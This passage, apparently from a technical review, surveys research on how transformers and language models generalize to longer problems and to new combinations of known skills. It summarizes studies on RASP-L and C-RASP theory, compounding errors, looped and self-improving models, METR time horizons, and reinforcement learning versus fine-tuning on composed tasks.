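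The RASP-L conjecture is that a transformer trained to near-perfection on short inputs is likely to succeed on longer ones under three conditions:

- A single transformer could solve the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program describes the solution.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

The idea behind it is that training tends to find the shortest program that fits the examples. For counting, that program is to look at the last number written, stop if it equals the target, and otherwise write the next number. This program does not depend on the sequence's length. But when every training sequence had the same length, the networks did not generalize to other lengths, as expected from the third condition.

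The researchers found simple programs for four tasks, and networks succeeded on longer inputs in all four. The researchers found no simple program for addition, parity or copying a sequence with repeated symbols, and networks failed on longer inputs in all three. This is good evidence for a pattern, but seven tasks is a small sample, and failing to find a simple program does not prove that none exists.

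Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, restated the conjecture in a form they could prove. They used a related language, C-RASP, whose programs count the tokens that meet some condition and then add, subtract or compare the counts. For example, a program that checks whether a text contains more a's than b's needs two counts and one comparison. A program can also refer to nearby tokens or to a repeating pattern of positions, such as every second one.

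Their theorem concerns an idealized learner that sees the correct output for every possible input of up to *n*/2 tokens, for some length *n*. From all the transformers that fit these outputs perfectly, the learner picks one that is almost as simple as possible. "Simple" here means, among other things, few layers, small parameters and little attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program exists for the task and *n* is large enough, the transformer it picks will be correct on every input of up to *n* tokens, twice the training length.

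They also proved that no C-RASP program can decide parity, and that addition and copying fall outside a broader class of tasks covered by the theorem. Their argument about copying considers how much information about the first half of an input is needed to handle the second half. For any task in the class, a message whose length grows with the logarithm of the input's length is enough, so going from a thousand tokens to a million would roughly double the message. But copying a thousand random bits requires all thousand of them. The theorem doesn't guarantee success on tasks outside the class, but that doesn't prove that every transformer will fail on somewhat longer inputs.

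The theory also predicted the results of ordinary training. Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150, using eight algorithmic tasks and 17 tasks of recognising patterns in strings. The networks succeeded on the 13 pattern tasks for which the researchers had found a C-RASP program and failed on the other four, for which they had proved that no program exists. One of these four, checking whether the last letter other than "e" is a "b", looks trivial. The researchers chose their training settings partly by accuracy on inputs of up to 100 tokens, so they used some examples longer than 50 tokens, though not as training data.

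Unlike the idealized learner, a real model trains on a sample of the possible inputs, adjusts its parameters in small steps, and may not find the simplest solution. The theorem also gives no figure for how large *n* has to be.

### How much data, and how long the examples must be

A guarantee that holds only above an unknown training length is of little practical use. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* that, for C-RASP as a whole, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length from the size of the program. An algorithm can do so for two restricted versions of the language, one that allows counts to be added but not subtracted, and another that does not allow a count to depend on another count.

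For these versions, the earlier limit on the number of training examples was doubly exponential in the size of the program. Zetzsche and colleagues reduced it to a single exponential. For scale, 2^10 is 1,024, while 2^1,024 has 309 digits. They noticed that the long strings needed to tell two programs apart can be repetitive enough to have short descriptions, such as "the letter a, a million times", and there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings. The limit applies to a learner that checks every program up to a given size against the examples, so it is not a prediction of how many examples a real network will need.

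Still, the upper limit on the number of training examples needed helps explain why networks fail to generalize on parity tasks that cap the number of a's. If correct strings can have at most 100 a's, a C-RASP program can solve the task by listing every allowed number (0, 2, 4 and so on up to 100). Since such a program exists, networks ought to generalize, but the list has 51 entries, and the limit grows exponentially with the list's length. Checking whether a string has more than 100 a's requires only the number 100, which takes seven binary digits. Networks learned this kind of counting task and extended it almost perfectly to longer strings. An upper limit does not prove that bounded parity needs so many examples, but the experiments fit that explanation.

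In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) used more than 200,000 training runs to search for the smallest training set from which a network could learn a task at the lengths it had trained on. One task was to add a list of numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If the list is 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 and the divisor is 5, the running remainders are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0.

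Transformers trained only on final answers failed on all but the smallest versions of the task. For lists of up to 20 numbers and a divisor of 5, they needed about 1,700 examples if they could write the running remainders after reading the whole list, and about 2 million if they had to give each remainder while reading the corresponding number. In the first format, a transformer can look back at the remainder it has just written, but in the second it can't, so it has to work out each one afresh from the input.

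Even within the training range, what a transformer learned at one length helped little at other lengths and sometimes hurt performance there. It seemed to learn a separate solution for each length. Recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a single internal state, used the same solution at different lengths. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that architectures that shared more of what they learned between lengths also tended to do better on lengths beyond the training data. However, recurrent networks had trouble when they had to read the whole list before writing any remainders, because they had to keep the list in memory.

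### How small errors build up

A model can have the right procedure and still fail on a long problem. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete 10 steps without an error about 90% of the time (0.99^10), but 100 steps only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). To complete 100 steps without an error about 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. If the model corrected half of its errors, the success rate at 100 steps would rise from 37% to about 61%. If most errors occurred in a few problems, more problems would be free of errors than calculated.

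Errors compound when a task has more steps, even if each step is as reliable as before. When a model fails to generalize to longer inputs, the steps themselves become less reliable because the problem is longer than those in training. Compounding alone can't explain why the parity networks fell to chance after five extra tokens, since they were almost perfect at slightly shorter lengths. Language models often decline more gradually, so it takes some arithmetic to separate the two causes.

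### Word problems with more steps

In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues took pretrained language models, trained them on short reasoning problems and tested them on longer ones. Their main set consists of word problems in which each step depends on the one before. For example, Joshua has 15 metres of rope, gets 14 more from Chris, and then has 5 more than Alex. How much does Alex have? The first step is 15 + 14 = 29, and the second is 29 − 5 = 24. Training problems had one to five steps, with 4,096 examples of each length, and test problems had up to 18 steps.

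The table shows accuracy before and after reinforcement learning on a random mixture of the short problems. The reward depended on the final answer and on using the required format.

| Model | 6 steps | 10 steps | 11–18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.16 → 0.87 | 0.05 → 0.60 | 0.03 → 0.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.70 → 0.98 | 0.62 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.87 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.59 → 0.81 | 0.33 → 0.53 | 0.20 → 0.28 |
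| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.83 → 0.88 | 0.69 → 0.75 |

Every model improved on problems longer than any it had trained on, though the gains on the longest problems varied by model. Llama-3.2-1B gained 71 points at six steps but only 24 on the longest problems. Llama-3.2-3B gained 43 points on the longest problems, more than it gained at six steps, where it had less room to improve.

The smallest Llama model's gain at six steps may be overstated. Before training, it scored lower at six steps (0.16) than at seven (0.27), and with only 128 test problems of each length, some of that difference is probably chance. At seven steps, its score rose from 0.27 to 0.74. It was also the only model that often broke the required answer format before training, so learning the format may account for part of its gain, even though the scoring was lenient. The 3-billion-parameter model is better evidence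 because it already followed the format nearly every time.

The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell more on longer problems than compounding errors alone would explain. After training, it solved 90% of five-step problems, which corresponds to about 98% accuracy per step if errors are independent. At that rate, it would have solved about 81% of ten-step problems and 74% of those with 11 to 18 steps. It solved 60% and 27%, respectively. Each step had become less reliable, perhaps because longer problems also contain more sentences, which makes it easier to lose track of the right number.

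In the second set of problems, models had to add up a list of numbers, such as how many vases each of several people owns. They were trained on lists of two to ten numbers and tested on lists of up to 19. Before training, Llama-3.2-1B solved 2% of the problems with 11 numbers and none of those with 16 or more. After reinforcement learning, it solved 93% of the former and 53% of the latter. The third set consisted of logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Models were trained on puzzles with three to six characters and tested on puzzles with seven to ten. Reinforcement learning again generally helped models that could already solve some of the puzzles, but the gains were smaller.

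Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions did worse, sometimes lowering accuracy on longer lists and longer logic puzzles below the zero-shot baseline. Mordig and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the structure of the training solutions instead of learning the rules. For the lists, this may be partly because the solutions add all the numbers in a single line, as in 2 + 5 + 7 + 4 + 6 = 24, without subtotals. A model that imitates this has to add the whole list at once, which gets harder as the list grows, whereas reinforcement learning lets it add one number at a time. The comparison is also inexact because reinforcement learning updated all of a model's parameters, while fine-tuning trained only a small set of added ones.

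People learn arithmetic from easy to hard, but ordering a model's training problems by difficulty, known as a curriculum, was not consistently better than mixing them at random. The researchers compared a random mixture with four planned orders, using the same number of training updates for each. Two orders moved one level at a time, one going up and the other down. Another began with the easiest problems and gradually added harder ones, and the last began with the hardest and gradually added easier ones. On the longest word problems, for instance, Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.27 with the mixture and 0.28 when the problems went from easy to hard.

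The easy problems may still have helped. A random mixture of one-step to five-step problems includes some that a weak model can solve, so reinforcement learning has successes to learn from at the start. A curriculum might matter more if most of the training problems were too hard for the model. The study did not test orders that adapt to a model's progress, nor did it measure whether a curriculum speeds up learning. The supervision gap recovered can't be calculated because it requires a hard-training score, and no model trained on problems with six or more steps.

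### When written reasoning helps

In these experiments, the models could write out their reasoning before answering. For addition, parity and running remainders, writing down intermediate results often lets models solve longer problems. But longer problems also require longer reasoning, which may be longer than any the model has practised.

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, compared two groups of pretrained models. They fine-tuned one group to write a proof and then the answer, and the other to give only the answer. For this they made a dataset of 23 million logical statements, each true or false, with proofs in the language of the proof checker Lean. They trained both groups on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements that needed longer proofs.

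The title refers to the shapes of the problem sets. A round loaf is a set with many different statements that each need fairly few steps, while a long thin loaf is a set with less variety and often many steps. Models that wrote proofs usually did better on the round sets, but models that answered immediately did better on the thin ones. The largest difference was about 50 percentage points, on statements about the pigeonhole principle, which holds that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two. Proofs of these statements can be extremely long.

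Surprisingly, reasoning in steps hurt most on the problems with the most steps. One reason is that the models often failed to finish their proofs and so gave no answer, although they made fewer ordinary mistakes than the models that answered immediately. The models that answered immediately may also have benefited from having only two possible answers, since some surface feature of a statement can be enough to guess the right one. Tong and colleagues trained the models to imitate fixed formal proofs, so their result may not apply to models that learn their own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning.

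They found a similar trade-off in a much simpler task, in which a one-layer transformer had to decide whether one symbol came before another in a chain. With more chains, accuracy on symbols farther apart fell quickly for networks that answered immediately, but not for those that first listed the symbols in the chain. With longer chains, listing became a disadvantage. Doubling the network's width let it learn chains twice as long if it answered immediately, but only about 1.4 times as long if it listed the symbols, because the relevant symbol was harder to pick out of a long list.

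The format of the reasoning matters as well as its length. Earlier proofs had shown that a transformer with written reasoning and suitable parameters can carry out any computation, but not that training would find those parameters. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, proved that with a fixed vocabulary, length generalization is guaranteed only for the far smaller set of problems that a circuit of fixed depth could solve. Written reasoning therefore loses its main theoretical advantage in this respect.

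The trouble comes from two operations, copying long strings and finding the most recent value of something that has changed several times. Kraus and colleagues deal with the first by giving each item in a problem its own label, like the letters in the addition example. For the second, they record changes instead of current values, so a model can work out the current value by counting changes, which a C-RASP program can do. They prove that with an unlimited supply of labels, a transformer can learn to carry out any computation in a way that extends to longer inputs, though this proof also assumes an idealized learner.

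The parity format uses counting instead of keeping track of position. For the input 1101, the network writes "even, odd, even, odd". It stops when it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input, and the last word is the answer. Small transformers trained on rows of up to 30 digits handled rows of 60 this way, while those that used an ordinary running record failed. On a harder task, tracking the order of five objects through a series of swaps and other rearrangements, labels alone extended success to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes as well improved results further. These results come from the three best of several training runs for each format, chosen partly by accuracy on longer inputs, so a typical run might do worse.

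The formats also helped existing language models without further training. When the prompt contained five examples with numbers as labels, three models with 7 to 70 billion parameters generally did better on long logical formulas and rearrangement problems, so changing the format can bring out an ability that a model doesn't use in the ordinary format.

### Looped models and self-made training examples

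A network could carry out a procedure that repeats one step by repeating the same computation. Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, built transformers that pass the input through the same block of layers repeatedly, with more passes for longer inputs. For parity, each pass can process one digit and update the running result. The network learns only from final answers, which it must produce after the right number of passes. Training inputs differ in length, and the number of passes matches the number of digits, so the block has to learn a step that works however often it repeats.

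Looped networks trained on parity with inputs of up to about 20 digits were almost perfect on inputs of more than 40 digits. On binary addition and copying, ordinary transformers failed on inputs ten tokens longer than the training maximum, while looped ones were still nearly perfect. The looped networks did this without letter labels or reversed answers. When the number of passes was not given, the pass after which the network's confidence was highest was usually a good stopping point.

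This approach requires the developer to know how many passes each training example needs, which is easy for parity but may be impossible for an open-ended question. Training also takes more computing power as the number of passes grows. Fan and colleagues tested small networks that each learned a single task made up of one repeated loop. Their method could not handle problems that require several different loops in sequence.

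A second remedy leaves the transformer's architecture unchanged and has the model generate its own longer training examples. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee and colleagues began with a model trained on short problems. They had it answer slightly longer ones, added its answers to the training data, and trained it again. After enough rounds, it could solve problems far longer than those it started with. They did this with arithmetic, mazes and string manipulation. The range of solvable problems could grow exponentially with the number of rounds, and pretrained models improved faster.

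People need to supply correct answers only for the short problems, so the method is attractive where nobody can label the long ones. But the model can end up training on its own mistakes. Wrong answers at one length lead to more at the next, until the errors overwhelm the useful examples. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche, and to prevent it they filter answers by length and by majority vote. If three models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, at least two of them will be right 97.2% of the time. But models that learned from the same examples may well make the same mistake, in which case a vote won't catch it. The method also needs problems whose difficulty increases in small steps, so that the model is already mostly right at each new level.

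### Tasks that take people hours or days

Language models now complete far longer tasks than any in these experiments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with a time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to complete tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. To calculate it, researchers record how long skilled people take on various tasks and estimate how the model's chance of success changes with that time, as the commentator foxphilip describes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

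Time horizons have grown quickly and now reach many hours. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks used in its original calculation took people eight hours or less, so METR needs longer tasks as models improve.

A model's horizon is shorter if it is measured at a success rate higher than 50%. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour, a model with a 10-hour horizon at 50% would have an 80% chance of completing a task of about 3 hours, and a 90% chance of completing one of about an hour and a half. The real relationship may differ, because a model that can run its code and read the error messages can correct many of its mistakes.

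These results show that models can do long tasks, but not that they learned to do so from short ones. Developers do not publish full details of the leading models' training data, which may include many tasks that take a person a day or more. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that the tasks used to measure progress are natural targets for reinforcement learning because a program can check the results. A model that completes a 25-hour programming project has gone only slightly beyond the lengths it trained on if it practised on 20-hour projects, and not beyond them at all if it practised on 40-hour ones.

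To test for length generalization, a developer would have to train on tasks of limited length and measure success on longer ones, as Mordig and colleagues did with five-step word problems. The tasks would also need to differ only in length. A day of programming usually requires switching between skills and is rarely one operation repeated hundreds of times.

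## Known skills combined in new ways

Someone who can convert currencies and calculate compound interest can usually work out what a savings account in another currency will be worth, even if they have never practised the two skills together. Compositional generalization is success on problems that combine skills in a new way or a new order, when each skill appeared in training. These problems need not be longer than the training examples.

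Neural networks used to be poor at combining known skills in new ways. In 2018, Lake and Baroni tested them with SCAN, a set of simple commands that a network has to translate into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. Some networks learned "jump" on its own, along with many longer commands that used other verbs, but almost always failed on "jump twice". In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues tested large language models on calculations such as long multiplication. They represented the calculations as graphs showing which intermediate results feed into which, and found that accuracy can fall as the graphs become more complex.

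Single skills are easier to teach and check than combinations, so it would be convenient for developers if practice on single skills were enough.

### Single operations and sequences of operations

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with data structures, which are ways of organising values in a computer, such as lists and trees. Suppose a model is given the list [1, 2, 3], with positions numbered from 0. It has to insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, and insert 5 at position 1. The list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], and finally [2, 5, 4, 3]. Inserting and deleting are the skills, and the model is scored only on the final list.

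The researchers represent each task as a dependency graph. Each node is one use of a skill, and an arrow between two nodes means that the second needs the output of the first. This assumes that a skill has one correct output for each input, which is true of skills that operate on lists but not of skills such as weighing honesty against kindness.

The graphs fall into three levels. In the first, the nodes form a line and all use the same skill, as when a model inserts ten items into a list. In the second, the nodes form a line but the skills vary, as in the example above, where the model has to switch between inserting and deleting and apply each operation to the list produced by the previous step. In the third, the graph has branches that merge, so one step may need two results that the model produced at different times.

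The branching task is to build a segment tree. The model splits a row of numbers in half, keeps splitting the halves until it reaches single numbers, and then combines the results on the way back up. Part of the task is to find the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest total. In the row 2, −1, 3, −4, the best run in the left half is 2 and the best in the right half is 3, but the best in the whole row is 2, −1, 3, which totals 4. To find it, the model adds the best run that ends at the middle (2 − 1 = 1) to the best run that starts there (3), and it may have written those two numbers far apart.

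At each level, He and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a model on single operations and another copy on whole sequences. Both copies trained for the same number of steps and earned a reward only for a correct final answer. Training used data structures with 5 to 10 items and sequences of 5 to 10 operations. Tests went up to 30. The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the first two levels used five kinds of data structure.

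Training on sequences improved accuracy on sequences at all three levels and mostly preserved or improved accuracy on single operations. Training on single operations often improved accuracy on those operations but did little for sequences. With repeated insertions, the gain on sequences was marginal. With mixed insertions and deletions, there was little or no gain, and models from the OLMo and Llama families gave the same result. Branching tasks were the hardest. The model trained on single operations was almost perfect on each separate skill, but its accuracy soon fell to near zero as the branching tasks grew. The model trained on whole branching tasks did much better, but its accuracy also dropped sharply with length.

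The design favours sequences because a training sequence contains seven or eight operations on average. With equal training steps, the second copy therefore practised several times as many operations as the first. The branching result may also have a simpler explanation than a failure to transfer, which is that training on single operations barely changed the model. Even the untrained model was almost perfect on the separate skills, and with this form of reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt succeeds, as Pikus and colleagues found with their easy problems.

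Training on sequences also has limits. It still helped when trees were more lopsided, or networks of links denser or sparser, than those in training, but it helped only modestly when the test required a skill that training had left out. For example, a model trained on trees that sort single numbers was tested on trees that sort points on a plane, which also requires splitting the points along a chosen direction. Training directly on that task raised accuracy far more. Gains were also modest when the researchers turned the same tasks into stories about clinic appointments or space travel.

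In a small test of tool use, where a model turns a request into calls to software functions, He and colleagues found the same asymmetry. They trained on either 300 requests that needed one call or 300 that needed several. Training on requests that needed several calls worked for both kinds, but training on single-call requests did not transfer well to those that needed several.

### Why accuracy on single steps guarantees so little

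He et al. prove an upper limit on how often a model fails at a sequence of operations. The limit is the model's error rate on single operations multiplied by a "coverage factor", which is at least the number of steps and is large when sequences lead to situations that are rare in single-operation training.

Suppose a model has to insert the numbers 1 to 10, one at a time, into an empty list. It can insert an item into any list of up to eight items but always fails when the list has nine. If the ten insertions are separate problems, it gets 90% of them right. But it never completes the sequence, because the last insertion is always into a nine-item list. If its errors were independent, with the same 90% accuracy on each insertion, it would complete the sequence about 35% of the time.

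A sequence of operations can produce unfamiliar situations even when it is no longer than the sequences in training. In the mixed sequences, 70% of operations were insertions, so lists grew by an average of 0.4 items per operation. A list that started with 10 items would have about 14 after ten operations, but lists in single-operation training started with at most 10.

In a branching task, two operations can be ready at the same time, and the model has to choose which to do next. Training examples with only one operation never include this choice, so a model with perfect accuracy on single operations may still handle it badly.

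Transfer from sequences to single operations is easier to explain than the reverse, because the first step of a sequence is a single operation. If a mistake in that step always makes the final answer wrong, a model that fails 5% of sequences can fail at most 5% of first steps. This argument doesn't apply to a model that goes back and corrects its mistakes.

### Learning from short written chains

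*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) reports results that look more hopeful. The experiments use a puzzle with six Greek letters and five operations: reverse the row, swap each letter for its partner, double every letter, remove neighbouring repeats, and move the first letter to the end. For example, swapping the letters in αγγ gives βδδ, moving the first letter to the end then gives δδβ, and removing repeats gives δβ.

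Qwen3-4B was fine-tuned to write out each step, including the current row and the operations still to do. For comparison, it was also fine-tuned to write only the final answer. The table shows accuracy by problem length.

| Training examples | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, written out | 92% | 63% | 36% | 22% |
| Three steps, written out | 99% | 96% | 89% | 79% |
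| Three and five steps, written out | 100% | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| Three steps, answer only | 76% | 30% | 11% | 5% |

Each training set contained about 5,000 operations in total, so the advantage of longer examples here does not come from more practice.

In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues removed one operation from every multi-step training example, so the model saw it only on its own. Accuracy on nine-step problems was still 87% when that operation was reversing and 67% when it was doubling, with the other three in between. The nine-step scores are the most informative because, if operations were chosen at random, about 87% of nine-step problems would include the missing operation, compared with only about half of three-step problems.

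So a model can use an operation in a chain after seeing it only alone. But the other four operations appeared in chains in 1,000 of the 5,000 training examples, so the model had already learned to follow a list of operations and only had to fit one more into it. The closest match to He and colleagues' training on single operations is the first row of the table, where accuracy falls to 22%. Compounding errors alone would lower accuracy only to 77% on nine steps, since a score of 92% on three steps corresponds to about 97% per step.

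Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on the error for a whole chain. Leaving aside a term for the limited number of training examples, it has this form:

Error on the whole task ≤ *c* × Σ (training error at step *i* + mismatch at step *i*)

The sum is over all steps. "Training error" is the model's average error on new examples of a given step from the same source as the training data. The constant *c* grows with the number of tokens in a step but not with the number of steps. The mismatch is the largest difference in error, for any model of the kind under study, between the states in the training data and those on the correct path through the test problem. A state is the model's full input when it generates the next step.

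If nine steps each have an error of 0.001 and no mismatch, the sum is 0.009. If the last four steps also each have a mismatch of 0.01, the sum is 0.049, more than five times as large.

The formula describes how errors add up, but it can't be used to predict a model's accuracy. With 20 tokens per step, the limit is smaller than the largest possible error only if the sum is below about 0.035. Liang and colleagues prove that in the worst case the total error grows in proportion to the sum, because an early mistake can persist through every later step.

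### Whether the mismatch reconciles the two papers

The mismatch explains much of the apparent disagreement. Unlike a model trained on single steps, a model trained on three-step problems has seen states in which several operations remain. Doubling also lengthens the row, so three doublings turn five letters into forty. When doubling appeared only in single-step examples, the rows in multi-step examples never grew, which may be why leaving doubling out of them did the most harm.

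Liang and colleagues tested the role of the state more directly by removing the remaining operations and the current input from the written steps. Average accuracy fell only from 97% to 96% on three-step problems, but from 85% to 68% on seven-step problems.

This could also explain why the two groups got different results from supervised fine-tuning. He and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on worked solutions did well at the training lengths but much worse on longer sequences, while Liang and colleagues' three-step model solved 79% of nine-step problems. Both groups tested at up to about three times the training length, but their worked solutions differed. He and colleagues' solutions recorded only the updated list after each operation, so the model had to find its place in the original instructions every time. In Liang and colleagues' solutions, the next operation was always at the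 front of a shrinking list.

Some of the difference remains unexplained. After training on single steps, Liang and colleagues' model solved 92% of three-step problems, while He and colleagues saw little or no gain on mixed sequences. Liang and colleagues' model may have been able to solve some of those problems before training, since the puzzle results do not include the untrained model. The training also differed. Liang and colleagues' examples showed how to write a record that the next step could use, whereas rewarding one correct operation gives no practice at that. Liang and colleagues' theory does not cover reinforcement learning, and its steps form a line, so it does not apply to choosing between branches.

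A more serious problem is that nobody measured the mismatch. It is defined over every model of a given kind, so it is impractical to calculate for a large network, and almost any failure could be attributed to it afterwards. Researchers could test for it indirectly by taking the intermediate lists from long sequences and giving each one to the model as a separate problem with one operation. If the model solves those problems but still fails on the sequences, it is having trouble keeping track of the sequence, and unfamiliar lists are not the cause.

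### Reinforcement learning without composed examples

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can produce new combinations of skills or only makes existing combinations more frequent. Their experiments differ in whether the model saw composed examples and at what stage of training.

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, had the most control over what their models had already seen, because they trained small transformers from scratch. (GRPO is group relative policy optimisation, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Pikus and colleagues used.) The problems were built from two operations on strings. One replaced each letter using a fixed table, and the other moved the first letter to the end. During pretraining, the models saw only problems that used the same operation twice. They then scored 0% on problems that used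 one of each, and reinforcement learning didn't help, even when it used those mixed problems.

When mixed problems made up 2.5% of the pretraining data, networks solved 75% of them before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then added up to 10 percentage points.

Ni and colleagues explain this with a formula for the best result that such training can reach when it also penalises departures from the base model:

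Chance of success after training = *aQ* / (1 − *Q* + *aQ*)

Here *Q* is the base model's chance of success, and *a* is a number above 1 that measures how strongly training favours rewarded answers. If *a* is 20, a 1% chance becomes 17% and a 50% chance becomes 95%, but a 0% chance stays at 0%.

The experiment is an extreme case because every pretraining problem repeated one operation, so a network could ignore the second instruction and still get everything right. And 2.5% of the 67 million pretraining examples is still about 1.7 million.

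*OMEGA* (2025) found a milder version of the same failure in mathematics. Reinforcement learning on separate skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two skills together.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reaches the opposite conclusion. A transformer first learned chains of simple symbol replacements, then received a reward only for correct final answers. It learned to solve new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved, even with many more attempts. The pretrained version's success rate was low but not zero, so this result is compatible with Ni and colleagues' formula. The pretraining data also contained chains, which may have taught the network to carry a result from one step to the next.

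Reinforcement learning can also raise scores by teaching a model which of its known methods to use on each problem. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) trained versions of a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards, or either way at random. All the versions first learned from puzzles of two to five steps and then had reinforcement learning on puzzles of six to nine. Those that knew one method levelled off at about 60% or 50%. Reinforcement learning produced no new method, but the version that knew both reached at least 95% because it learned to work forwards when the unknown was the result and backwards when it was the starting value.

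### Reinforcement learning with composed examples

The more positive studies all include combinations in the training data and test on different or larger ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues conclude in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that models can learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. Practice at composing in one task also helped with a second task where the model had never had reinforcement learning on composed problems, but only if it already knew that task's basic skills. Training on the same data by next-token prediction produced neither effect.

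Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. For example, 3, 3, 8 and 8 can make 24 as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). The training puzzles had three or four numbers, so all of them already combined operations. The researchers held back one pattern, A ÷ B + C, and every four-number pattern that extends it. Before reinforcement learning, the model could write such expressions but very rarely used them on puzzles they would solve. After reinforcement learning on other patterns, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used them correctly, first with three numbers and then with four. In separate runs that held back no pattern, models of the same size found at least one correct answer in 32 attempts for 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number puzzles.

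The shape of an expression affected how reliably these models used it. When the last operation was a division, 88% of their answers were correct if each side of the division had two numbers, 77% if the left side had three, and 61% if the right side had three. The example above is of the last kind, where a model has to write "8 ÷" before it has worked out what to divide by. Shape made less difference for a 7-billion-parameter model, whose figures were 91%, 83% and 80%.

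Balanced expressions were the easiest here, although branching tasks were the hardest for He and colleagues. But a balanced four-number expression merges two short branches once, while a segment tree for 16 numbers requires 15 merges.

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, made composed examples from ordinary mathematics problems. One easy problem might be to find how many pencils are left when Tom takes 5 from a box of 12, and another to find the cost of four bus tickets at £3 each. We can join them by calling the number of pencils left X, defining Y as 4 less than X, and changing the ticket price to £Y. The answer is still £12, but a model now has to solve the first problem before it can solve the second.

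Joining problems is useful when people can label only easy ones, because the answer to the joined problem comes from the original answers and nobody has to solve anything harder. It also lets a model learn more from problems it has already mastered. Xu and colleagues took 7,200 problems that a partly trained model solved every time. Training the model on pairs of these problems joined together raised its average score on six tests by 2.7 points. Making up to 32 attempts at each original problem, to find a wrong answer to learn from, raised it by 0.4 points.

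Models trained on pairs of linked problems were tested on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% of the chains, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. A 30-billion-parameter model solved 78%, compared with 58%. Some of this advantage may come from familiarity with the linking sentences, which the comparison models had never seen. On ordinary tests, the smaller model scored an average of only 3.3 points higher than its comparison model.

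Xu and colleagues also tested whether the link between problems mattered, using training sets of about 12,000 problems. Training on the original problems gave an average score of 28.1%, compared with 30.3% for linked pairs and 24.8% for two problems placed side by side without a link. When they kept the link but supplied the first problem's answer, the score was 28.0%, so the benefit depended on the model having to find that answer and use it.

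Training on separate problems can still help with joined ones. Another small model, trained with reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics problems, improved by 6.6 points on joined problems and 2.3 points on the originals. These ordinary problems usually have several steps already, unlike a single insertion into a list.

### Separate skills first, combinations second

The two kinds of training can also be used in sequence. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, wrote biographies of invented people and trained a model on some of the facts, while giving others only in the prompt. For example, the prompt might name a magazine's new chief editor, and the question might ask for the occupation of the editor's business partner. The model has to read the editor's name in the prompt, then recall who the partner is and what the partner does.

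Researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions that needed only memory or only the prompt, and another on questions that needed both. On mixed questions that linked familiar relations in new ways, the first model scored 28% and the second 76%. An untrained model should score close to zero because the people in the questions are invented, so training on the separate skills would recover about 37% of the supervision gap. This may understate the value of learning the skills separately, because the mixed training set was twice as large. On questions involving a relation that no training question had used, the model trained on separate skills did better, scoring 24% to the other's 18%.

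Cheng and colleagues then trained both kinds of model with reinforcement learning on 12,800 mixed questions. The model that had learned the two skills separately nearly doubled its scores. Models that had learned from fewer mixed questions, and so started at a similar level, gained almost nothing. Models that had learned only one of the two skills did not generalize well either.

The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning created a new skill, because the model with separate skills did worse than the version later trained with reinforcement learning, even when both had up to 512 attempts at each question. But the earlier model may already have had the ability and succeeded too rarely for this test to detect it. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has only a 5% chance of succeeding within 512.

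Even before reinforcement learning, each training question linked two to five facts, so the model had practised linking facts, but not combining memory with the prompt. The reinforcement learning then trained it on that combination. The study therefore supports teaching skills separately before combining them, but it does not support leaving combinations out of training altogether.

Cheng and colleagues also looked at the questions that the model with separate skills got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, 86% of the model's first mistakes came at a step that relied on the prompt, usually early in the chain. Afterwards, 70% came at a step that required recalling a fact from training, usually near the end. The model had become much better at moving between the prompt and its memory, but it still failed when it could not recall the fact it needed.

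## Rare facts

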